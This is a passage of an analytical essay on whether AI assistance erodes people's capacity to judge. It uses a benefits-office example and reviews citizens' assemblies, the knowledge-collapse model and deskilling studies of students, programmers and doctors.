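Yao accepts that no society can require everyone to master every operation they depend on, and looks instead for enough capacity across three groups. People affected by a decision need a way to get reasons and help. Intermediaries such as caseworkers, teachers and lawyers need enough independent judgment to avoid approving decisions automatically. Professional and public communities need forums where they can argue about standards and revise them.

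In the rent case, the applicant has to know that she can ask why her brother counts. The caseworker has to understand the household rule well enough to see that the brother's lease matters. Welfare lawyers, tenants' groups and legislators have to be able to find out that the office counts visiting brothers, and press for a different rule if they think this one is unfair. None of them has to do the others' part. Yao compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens leave lawmaking to representatives but can hold them to account through journalism, opposition, courts and public argument.

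According to Yao, such a chain loses the capacity to judge when everyone in it assumes that someone else still understands the work. The applicant assumes that the caseworker has read her file. The caseworker assumes that policy staff approved the way the software treats relatives, and the policy staff assume that appeals would have exposed any mistake. Each assumption is reasonable, so nobody is obviously at fault, and a staff survey would find most people confident that someone understands how the office decides these cases. A better check would be to ask each person who that someone is, and to follow the answers until somebody gives a reason for counting the brother.

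### Two experts and five hundred objections

An office may also keep people who understand the work, but too few of them. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year and applicants contest 5% of the decisions, or 500. Re-examining a case properly takes three hours, so the office needs 1,500 hours a year. Only two staff members can still do this work, and each has 600 hours a year for it. In those 1,200 hours they can re-examine 400 cases, which leaves 100 applicants without a proper answer.

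In general, let *N* be the number of decisions, *p* the share that applicants contest, *h* the hours that each re-examination takes, *k* the number of experts and *H* the hours each expert has. The office can re-examine every contested case only if

*N* · *p* · *h* ≤ *k* · *H*

The table shows how the result changes when one thing about the office is different.

| Situation | Contested cases | Hours needed | Hours available | Cases not re-examined |
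|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 100 |
| One expert leaves | 500 | 1,500 | 600 | 300 |
| Each expert spends 100 hours training others | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 167 |
| The office decides twice as many cases | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Caseworkers settle 100 objections themselves | 400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Applicants contest only 2% of decisions | 200 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 |

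Training successors makes the shortage worse at first, which gives a busy manager a reason to postpone the training. The fifth row shows that if ordinary caseworkers can resolve one objection in five, perhaps by asking for a lease and correcting the draft, the two experts can deal with the rest.

The last row looks even better, with half the experts' time to spare, because applicants are contesting fewer decisions. The decisions may have improved, or the letters may be so hard to follow that people give up. The office can't tell which from its workload figures. If affected people lose the ability to object, those figures will no longer show a shortage of experts.

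Software could also relieve the shortage. If it collected the records for each appeal and cut the time from three hours to 2.4, the experts could re-examine all 500 cases. They would still have to look for evidence the software had missed the first time, which may be the slowest part of the work.

### Being consulted and sharing power

The public can play its part in the chain only if it has some influence over the rules. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways US officials involved residents in planning programmes that were supposed to benefit them. The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are participation only in name. Above them are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism. The top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of citizen power.

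Suppose the agency is revising its definition of a household. If it posts leaflets about the new definition, it is informing people, and if it surveys tenants first, it is consulting them. Arnstein called consultation alone a sham because it doesn't assure people that officials will consider their views. Giving tenants seats on an advisory panel would be placation, since officials have "the continued right to decide". Partnership begins when tenants can negotiate over the definition. With delegated power they have most of the seats on the body that decides, and with citizen control they run the programme.

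Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification. The ladder ranks people by their power, which is only part of participatory capacity. A board with a tenant majority that adopts whatever definition the software recommends would rank near the top, though its members would have judged very little. An advisory panel might understand the definition better than anyone in the agency and still be unable to change it. People need both some understanding and some power to take an *effective* part.

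A higher rung also isn't always better for a decision about one person. Tenants may deserve a vote on how a household is defined, but few applicants would want neighbours to vote on whether a brother belongs to their household.

For the same reason, helping to design a tool is different from helping to make judgments with it. Suppose tenants helped design the benefits software as full partners and agreed that relatives who stay regularly and send money should count as part of the household. When the applicant is refused two years later, neither she nor those tenants have had any part in deciding whether that rule fits a man with a lease in another town. A caseworker may have the opposite problem if she can correct any draft but has no say in how the software defines a household.

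Design decisions affect thousands of files, so people who take part in them may have far more influence than anyone who handles a single case. But they have to decide before the cases arrive, and a later update can undo what they agreed. An agency cannot address a complaint about one refusal by describing its design workshops. Yao also warns that AI may make people who design templates and approve exceptions more capable and people who receive the finished service less capable, and proposes distributional audits to find out who gains and who loses.

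### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people a larger part in judging. Organisers choose a broadly representative group at random, and its members hear evidence, question experts and agree on recommendations. Governments and other organisations have held more than a thousand assemblies and similar forums. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on such assemblies, argues in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* that they also build "deliberative muscles", abilities that grow with practice and weaken without it. The paper names seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

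AI could do some of this work. A language model can sort a day's discussion into themes in minutes, while a group might need hours. But a facilitator told DemocracyNext that sorting the ideas was the central part of the process, and others said that the group lost energy when AI took it over. A more extreme proposal would replace participants with simulated people, built from behavioural data, to predict what the public would think. Even if the prediction were accurate, citizens would not have listened to each other or learned anything.

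DemocracyNext borrows a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer to tell helpful tools from harmful ones. A tool is *complementary* if the human ability persists after the tool is gone, as arithmetic does for someone who has trained on an abacus. It is *competitive* if the ability declines. This tests unaided skill, and it gives the wrong answer about translation. A participant who relies on live translation can't follow the discussion when the translation stops, but while it runs she can listen, object and change her mind. DemocracyNext approves of translation because it leaves all the deliberative work to the participants, and whether a tool does that seems the better test.

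Much of what AI could do to widen participation also does well on that test. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and software gave participants a summary of the day in their own language after a facilitator had checked it. Captions help people who can't hear the discussion, and podcasts or videos may reach people who wouldn't read a long information pack. Yao also accepts that AI can expand people's agency by removing barriers and making expertise easier to get. An applicant who finds official letters difficult could have an assistant explain the refusal and help her write an appeal about her brother's lease.

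Such help would make applicants better able to object, but the benefits office would receive more appeals and still need someone to consider them. If applicants contested 8% of decisions instead of 5%, the office would have 800 cases to re-examine, and the same two experts would leave 400 of them untouched.

The Habermas Machine, a harder case, drafts a group statement from participants' written opinions and revises it after they criticise the draft. In experiments that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. DemocracyNext objects that the participants never deal directly with one another, and doubts that this counts as deliberation. Participants still practise giving reasons and criticising a draft, so they lose less than people whom a simulation replaces, but they don't have to listen to someone who disagrees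 with them.

The evidence that assemblies improve people's abilities is stronger than the evidence that AI weakens them. DemocracyNext cites studies in which participants became more tolerant of other people's political views, trusted fellow citizens more and talked more about politics with family and colleagues. Some of these effects may be due to the kind of people who accept an invitation to an assembly. For most AI tools, nobody has tested what participants can do afterwards, and DemocracyNext says it has to reason deductively about the likely effects. An assembly of 40 gives only 40 people practice, so assemblies can make a society more capable only if there are a great many of them or if participants spread what they learned.

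### Preserving judgment in institutions

Institutions also need a way to act on what their members and the public know. Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, defines judgment preservation as keeping people meaningfully able to interpret, supervise and justify what an institution does as machines take over more of the work. Howarth starts from the premise that a system's ability to do a task doesn't give it the authority to do so. Staff may at first treat a system's draft as advice and later treat it as the decision, although no one authorised that change.

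Howarth proposes four safeguards:

- a written limit on what the system may do, for which cases and at what stakes;
- a fresh check, before any consequential step, that the case is still within that limit;
- reviewers with the knowledge, time, authority and backing to intervene;
- records that show where people overrode the system and where it failed, so that the institution can change its practice.

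In the benefits office, the limit might allow the software to add up incomes but not to decide who belongs to a household. The check would then stop the draft that counted the brother, and a caseworker would have to decide whether he belonged. If the office discovered such a mistake only on appeal, it should use the records to look for other refusals that rest on bank transfers. If it corrected only that one file, the software would still count the next applicant's visiting brother as part of the household.

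Howarth offers no data on whether these safeguards work, but the proposal shows how a group can have an ability that isn't simply the sum of its members' abilities. Two offices with equally skilled staff may differ greatly in the mistakes they can correct if only one lets a caseworker stop a letter or passes her findings to the people who control the software.

Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, calls a related ability "collective learning capacity". To have it, institutions must be able to recognise and retain relevant knowledge, pass it to one another, protect people who raise a serious challenge, authorise a correction, and keep a workable alternative. Tran derived these five conditions from 72 works on subjects including national control over AI and organisational learning. Tran chose the works deliberately and did not aim to be exhaustive, so the review supports a proposal about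 what to look for but doesn't measure how common the capacity is.

Two invented hospitals illustrate why the last conditions matter. In one, a committee has the authority to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to manage without it. The other could easily switch to a different system, but nobody there is obliged to consider a well-founded complaint. Expertise alone would not solve either problem. Tran also notes that changing suppliers doesn't prove that an institution has learned anything, since the reason might be a budget cut. Evidence of learning would have to show that a particular concern led to a decision and then to a change in practice. The review's national statistics for the United States, China and France cover resources such as research and infrastructure, but largely do not measure correction or the ability to switch.

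### The knowledge collapse model

A whole community can also lose knowledge when every member has good reasons for relying on AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a theoretical economic model to show how this might happen. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

In the model, a good decision combines two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge*, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. *Context-specific knowledge*, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one person's situation. Under the model's assumptions, context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. People who work to understand their own situation also produce a little general knowledge, which the next generation can use, but they ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make.

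The AI in the main version gives only context-specific advice. Better advice lets people make good decisions with less effort, so each of them gains at first. But when they make less effort, they also leave behind less general knowledge.

Let *X* be the precision of the community's general knowledge and *Y* the precision of what a person knows about her own situation. The value of her effort depends on the product *G*(*X*) · *G*(*Y*), where *G* is the probability that an estimate is accurate enough to be useful. *Y* is the sum of the precision she gets from her prior knowledge, her own effort, and the AI. Because the two probabilities multiply, more general knowledge makes her effort more worthwhile. Better AI makes her effort less worthwhile, because the AI's contribution adds to hers and each further gain in *Y* is worth less.

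The stock of general knowledge changes from one generation to the next as follows:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1 / [ Σ² + 1 / (*X*ₜ + λ · *I* · *e*ₜ) ]

Here *e*ₜ is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces. Σ² represents changes in the world that make old knowledge less accurate. If the world never changed, Σ² would be zero and knowledge would accumulate without becoming outdated.

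The long-run stock of general knowledge depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which measures how strongly people's effort responds to changes in its reward. At ε = 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. If ε is below 4, the stock settles at a positive level, though better AI lowers that level. If ε is above 4, there can be a tipping point, and a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses it all. Once the AI is accurate enough, the community loses its general knowledge however much it started with. Everyone then has excellent advice about their own situation but can't use it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

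The figure 4 comes from how effort changes when little general knowledge is left. The effort needed to maintain the stock, *X*, is then proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to the power ε/2. If ε is 6 and the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter but the effort people choose falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps declining. If ε is 2, the effort people choose falls only by half, which is more than enough for the stock to recover.

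Under a further technical assumption, long-run welfare peaks at one level of AI accuracy and falls beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately making the AI's advice less accurate. Where general knowledge can collapse, their best policy may be to withhold the advice until that knowledge recovers, and then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. A summary by the MIT Stone Center calls this two-phase policy necessary, but in the paper the first phase is unnecessary if the community still has enough general knowledge.

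Pooling knowledge more widely always raises welfare in the model, but the accuracy a community can tolerate before collapse grows only with the logarithm of *I*. The way people pool knowledge may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a related paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. Benefits offices that all adopt the same supplier's model might lose local knowledge in this way, though nobody has tested that.

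### Objections to the model

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises several objections to the model, including that AI might produce general knowledge itself. One extension of the model already allows for this, for example in mathematics, where software can check a proof. In that version, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. Another extension lets AI improve the pooling of human knowledge. There, the stock still falls to zero as the advice becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough.

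The objection that nobody has measured ε is more serious, because the tipping point depends on it. Economists' estimates of how individual workers' hours respond to pay are usually below 1. Effort at learning may respond more strongly, since it is easier to skip reading about a problem than to skip a shift, but 4 would still be a large response. The best-known evidence, a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on the programming site Stack Overflow, is consistent with the model but does not show that collapse is likely, because programmers may still be learning things they no longer post.

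Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to the model's assumptions that everyone in a generation makes the same effort and that generations never overlap. Real communities include older people who teach younger ones, and some people enjoy learning whatever the reward. If even a few people kept learning at a fixed rate, they would add a constant amount to the stock of knowledge in each period. That has the same effect in the equation as AI-generated knowledge, so a few committed experts would prevent complete collapse, although the stock might still settle at a low level.

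This supports the view that a group can keep its capacity in a few members, but the model understates how hard it is for those members to share what they know. It assumes that general knowledge, once produced, is available to everyone in the community without any time or effort. In the benefits office, the two experts' knowledge reaches an applicant only if one of them has three hours to spend on the case.

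### When only a few people can judge

Judging from medicine, a small group of experts can serve everyone else well. Most patients could never assess a cardiologist's reasoning, and few people think patients have lost anything by leaving cardiology to specialists. A benefits agency might argue that its two experts are specialists too, and that ordinary caseworkers and applicants need only the results.

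But cardiologists spent years treating ordinary patients first, and a patient who doubts one of them can consult another who trained elsewhere. An office whose junior staff only approve drafts has nobody to promote when an expert leaves. It can hire someone from another office, but not if the other offices have made the same plan. Each office bears the cost of training its caseworkers, while other offices share the benefit. Every office may therefore train too few, for the same reason that people in the knowledge collapse model make too little effort.

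A small group is also hard to check. Hardwig's exceptions for self-interested or dishonest experts help only if somebody can notice the problem. If the two experts wrongly agree that regular visitors always count, they will reject every appeal like the applicant's, however carefully they re-examine it. Yao warns that keeping some experts is not enough if most people affected by decisions can't find out the reasons or get a mistake corrected. A third expert with the same training would reduce the backlog but might not expose the mistake. A welfare lawyer who understood the rule and could take the case to a tribunal would probably expose it.

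Whether it is enough for the group to have the capacity also depends on why the capacity matters. If the aim is to make decisions answerable, a caseworker who can't explain a refusal does little harm so long as she can quickly reach someone who can. But if, as Ferdman argues, people's lives go better when they exercise judgment themselves, she doesn't get that benefit from her colleagues' abilities, and the office could meet Yao's standard even if most people in it spent their working lives approving drafts.

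## Does assistance weaken what people can do without it?

An office that relies on a few experts to correct its software needs those experts to stay skilled. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which Ferdman draws on to defend dull work, Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. She wrote about industrial plants where a machine runs the process and an operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. The operator is there because the designers could not automate everything. But operators keep their skill by controlling the process, which the machine now does for them.

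According to Bainbridge, operators lose manual skill and knowledge when they don't use them. A practised operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, while someone out of practice overcorrects and may make the process swing back and forth. People also recall best the knowledge they use often. Operators need an up-to-date picture of the plant as well. Those who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over from a machine during an emergency doesn't have that time.

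Taking over from a machine also requires more skill than routine operation, because the machine usually fails when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge noticed that many automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, which the next generation would not have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

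The benefits office has the same problem when its server fails. The caseworkers have to decide files by hand, and the better the software has been, the longer they have gone without doing so. Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but she doesn't say how fast people lose a skill, or whether they lose the same skills when a machine drafts letters as when it runs a boiler.

Researchers have tested what people can do after using AI. People may do badly without a tool because they never learned the skill, because they have lost it, or because they still have it but don't want to make the effort. Several of the studies measured learning or effort rather than loss of skill, though writers often cite all of them together as evidence of deskilling.

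### Learning something new with help

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Some practised as usual, some had a chatbot that would give them answers, and some had an AI tutor that gave hints instead. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. Compared with students who had practised as usual, the chatbot group then scored 17% worse on an exam taken without AI, and the tutor group showed no significant difference.

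The tutor more than doubled the students' practice scores and avoided the harm, but it didn't clearly teach them more than ordinary practice did. A school that looked only at practice work would have considered both tools a great success. The students were learning new material, so the exam result means that chatbot users learned less, not that they lost an ability they already had.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among programmers. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using instructions and web searches. Half could also ask an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

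The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experience did not seem to protect people from learning less about an unfamiliar library when they used AI.

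The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors while working, and those with AI only one. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works, so Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by getting stuck. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with.

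In a larger experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), 480 management consultants each did two of three data-science tasks outside their normal skills, then answered questions about all three (BCG, 2024). *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes the tasks and grading. The consultants did the tasks better with AI. But when they answered the questions without it, they knew no more than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources, as Trattner (2026) reports in *Verification Learning Theory*.

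In Fortune (2024), members of the research team compared AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that lets its wearer lift more without making her stronger. The comparison fits the result, which is milder than those from the school and the programming experiment. The consultants who used AI did better work than their colleagues and ended up with the same knowledge, which is a poor outcome only for an employer who expected the work to train them.

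The same difference would appear between two kinds of new recruit at the benefits office. A recruit who would otherwise have learned to assess households by hand loses some practice with every file the software decides for her. But if the software lets a recruit hired to answer the telephone decide simple claims, she may learn little from it, but she hasn't lost anything, because she would never have assessed households without it.

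### Giving up when the help disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens immediately after AI help ends. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that had been supplied with each answer, so they could type "answer?" and copy its reply. After 11 or 12 problems, the assistant was removed without warning, and everyone had three more to solve alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension, with five questions before the unaided test.

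Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and there was no penalty for being wrong, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for the last three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
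| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues wanted to compare people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people who couldn't do fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. The check excluded 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in correct answers then fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

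In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They got 65% of the final problems right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. They also scored 11 points below their own pretest, while the group that never had AI stayed about level. This suggests that copying answers hurt their performance, but participants had chosen how to use the AI. The 12% who had AI but said they did not use it got 89% right, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Since those two groups had done almost the same thing, much of the gap between them must come from differences between the people in them. The pretest showed no significant differences, but it had only three easy problems and could well have missed some.

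Adults who learned fractions at school don't forget them in fifteen minutes. The people with AI had missed some practice just before the test, and many of them may also have lost the will to continue. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a machine answers in seconds, people come to expect problems to take less time, and working one out alone starts to feel like more effort. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of.

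Giving up might also be sensible. If the benefits software fails at ten o'clock and the technicians expect to fix it by noon, a caseworker may reasonably leave the difficult files until the afternoon. That delays the applicants by two hours. It matters more if she stops looking into difficult questions whenever the software can't answer them. Three fraction problems can't show whether she would, especially when nothing depended on the answers.

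### Experienced doctors

Studying doctors who have done a procedure thousands of times is a better test of whether people lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a tool. The tool was available for only some procedures, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of six patients in every hundred, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about two to about ten.

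These doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies (Lenharo 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*), so a decline within three months would be remarkably quick. But Budzyń and colleagues used existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the two periods may have differed because of the patients, the season, or a trend that had already begun. If more low-risk patients came in the second period, doctors would have found fewer adenomas even if their skills had not declined. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. Figures from similar doctors who worked without AI throughout the same six months would have helped.

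*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure Norway's national registry uses because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

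| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their detection rate was still higher afterwards, at 36.3%, than in the first phase, but the difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for who did each procedure. Three of these doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase, and most of the procedures came from doctors who had found more polyps from the start. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed in any phase.

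Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies, and the Norwegian article suggests how both results could be true. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If people pay less attention on days when their usual help is missing, the effect could disappear once the help is gone for good. The Polish researchers described doctors as becoming "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI, which sounds more like a change in effort than a loss of skill.

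But the Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are roughly compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. The tool had not improved these doctors' results, so they may have paid little attention to it, in which case it would not have weakened their skills. The inexperienced doctors had an average of about a year and a half between the first and last phases to gain experience, and this normal progress could have hidden some harm from the AI.

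Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after their hospital introduced it. That study has the same problem with time. In a US survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Physicians seem more certain about this than the evidence allows.

Doctors who use the colonoscopy tools still do most of the work, including guiding the camera, watching the screen and deciding what to remove. Software that takes over a whole task for years could have a larger effect, and Lenharo describes one such case. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This case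 is the closest to what Bainbridge described, but the study covered only one group of accountants and didn't compare them with accountants who had kept doing the work by hand.

### Workers who kept what they learned

Assistance can also leave people better at a job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during customer conversations, and agents could use or change them. Tsipursky reports that agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and that the least experienced improved most.

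The assistant sometimes broke down, so the researchers could see how agents managed without it. Agents who had used it kept some of their improvement during these outages. The less experienced ones had also begun to communicate more like the company's best agents. These agents were doing their real jobs, and the result was the opposite of what happened to the students with the chatbot.

The evidence comes from one company, and the outages were not randomized. They were also short, so they show more about what agents remembered from recent weeks than about what they would know after a year without AI. An agent who copies a good way of calming an angry customer can also use it in the next conversation, whereas a student who copies the answer to one equation has nothing to use on the next. Tsipursky suggests that revising the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted helped agents, but adds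 that the studies did not test this.

A caseworker in the benefits office might learn to write clearer letters by reading several hundred drafts. She is less likely to learn to judge when a brother counts as part of a household, because the drafts give her the conclusion and she rarely finds out whether it was right.

### Skills and basic abilities

Some people fear that AI will make them less intelligent in general, as well as worse at particular tasks. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, consider a general decline less likely. They distinguish skills, which people learn through practice, from basic cognitive abilities such as selective attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). They think handing a whole task to AI will almost certainly interfere with learning the skill and may cause people to lose a skill they already have.

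Cash and colleagues base their argument about basic abilities on research into "brain training". People who practise a memory game get better at that game but rarely improve at anything much different. If months of practice can barely raise basic abilities, the researchers reason, a lack of practice may not lower them much either.

The inference is reasonable but not secure, because something can be hard to improve and still easy to harm. Few people can train themselves to concentrate much better, for example, but one bad night's sleep will make them concentrate worse. Cash and colleagues also mention schooling as an exception, since it appears to raise basic abilities modestly. They leave open whether relying on AI for decades, or from early childhood, could lower them.

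Even if they are right, this is only limited reassurance about participatory capacity. Assessing a household is a skill, and a caseworker with an excellent memory who has never learned what makes two people a household still can't tell the applicant why her brother counts. Knowledge matters too. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people researched a topic with either AI or Google, then gave advice to a friend without looking anything up. Those who had used AI had learned less, and readers rated their advice as less helpful.

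The distinction does suggest that losses may be repairable. Someone whose attention and memory are intact should be able to relearn a skill, given time and a teacher. Cash and colleagues ask whether refresher training could maintain skills in workplaces that use AI, and how often people would need it. Bainbridge had raised much the same question about plant operators, and nobody yet has a good answer for AI.

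### The missing long studies

Yao and Ferdman are concerned with what happens to people over a career, but no experiment here randomly assigned people to years of work with or without AI. Sessions in the experiments by Liu and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes, and the programmers took at most a little over an hour. The Polish study covered six months. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three years, but every doctor used the AI, so there was no comparison group.

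Trattner mentions a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people discussed doubtful claims with an AI. The discussions improved their judgments at the time, but their accuracy on new claims without the AI fell over the course of the study. This study also lacked a comparison group, so the decline may have occurred because participants became bored or because the later claims were harder.

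*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials can measure what people learn but include few people, while AI companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people but don't measure what they learned. Students do much better on assignments where they can use AI than in supervised exams without it, but AI may not explain the whole difference, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

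A long trial would be hard to run because people in the comparison group would have to avoid AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite stricter instructions. Those sessions were short, and few people would keep to such a rule for years, especially if colleagues who used AI were finishing work earlier. The AI would also change during the trial. Companies have already replaced the tools described in several of the studies above.

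Better tools won't necessarily do less harm. Trattner proposes a theory in which an assistant that is always right may teach people less than one that sometimes makes mistakes. It applies to people who practise judging claims with an assistant and then read a correct explanation from another source. Suppose that someone tells a trainee how often the assistant is right, a share Trattner calls ρ₀. After seeing *n* of its answers, of which *m* were right, she estimates its reliability as

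ρ̂ = (κ · ρ₀ + *m*) / (κ + *n*)

where κ is the number of answers that the original statement is worth to her. If she was told that the assistant is right 80% of the time, κ is 10, and she then sees 40 correct answers in a row, her estimate rises to (8 + 40) / 50, or 96%. The more reliable she thinks it is, the less often she checks the evidence herself. Each check strengthens her memory of the rule she applied, even if she gets the answer wrong, while reading the explanation without checking adds much less. A better assistant therefore leaves her with less practice and, months later, with less ability to judge alone.

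This is close to Bainbridge's point about the most reliable plants. Trattner has tested the idea only in computer simulations, which show what follows from its assumptions but not whether those assumptions are true. As Trattner accepts, the assumption that people learn little from explanations is doubtful for beginners, who often learn well from worked examples.

Bainbridge's observation about generations also applies to the results so far. Experienced doctors and programmers learned their work before they had AI, so a finding that they have lost no skill doesn't show that people who start their careers with AI will reach the same level. The benefits office could test its twenty-year veterans every January, find them as good as ever, and still not know that the newer staff might be less capable when the veterans retire.

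### What a test without the tool can show

All these studies measure unaided skill, so a poor score doesn't by itself show a loss of participatory capacity. The trainee who had the draft changed would also have scored poorly.

A test without the tool directly measures whether people could take over if it failed. An agency that must keep paying rent during a power cut should know how many of its caseworkers can decide a case by hand. This is a practical problem of resilience, which the agency could also solve in other ways, such as buying a second system.

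Such a test may also measure knowledge that people need when they work with the tool, depending on its questions. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with this in mind. They left out questions that required writing code, partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct slips in it. They asked people to find errors, read code and explain concepts, because programmers need these abilities to supervise AI-written code. Their result is therefore more worrying for participatory capacity than the results about fractions. A caseworker who can no longer add up incomes can use a calculator, but one who can't find the mistake in a draft may approve it.

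Even so, the programmers took the quiz with the assistant switched off. At work, a programmer who didn't understand an error could ask the assistant to explain it, try the explanation out and ask again. Some low scorers might do this well and others might accept the first explanation they got, but the quiz doesn't measure this difference.

A good test score can also mislead. Richardson and colleagues call two systems "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same outputs, however they work inside. Two caseworkers may decide the same eight of ten test files correctly, one because she understands households and the other because she remembers how the office usually decides. Telling them apart would take an unusual file, such as one involving a brother with a lease in another town. And even a caseworker with a perfect score may never use what she knows if she has four minutes for each file and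 a manager who counts her rejections.

Most of the tests also measure whether people can give the right answer, which is only one part of participating in a judgment. The students didn't have to decide whether a problem was worth solving, and the doctors didn't have to defend a finding against an objection. None of the participants had to revise a decision after new evidence arrived.

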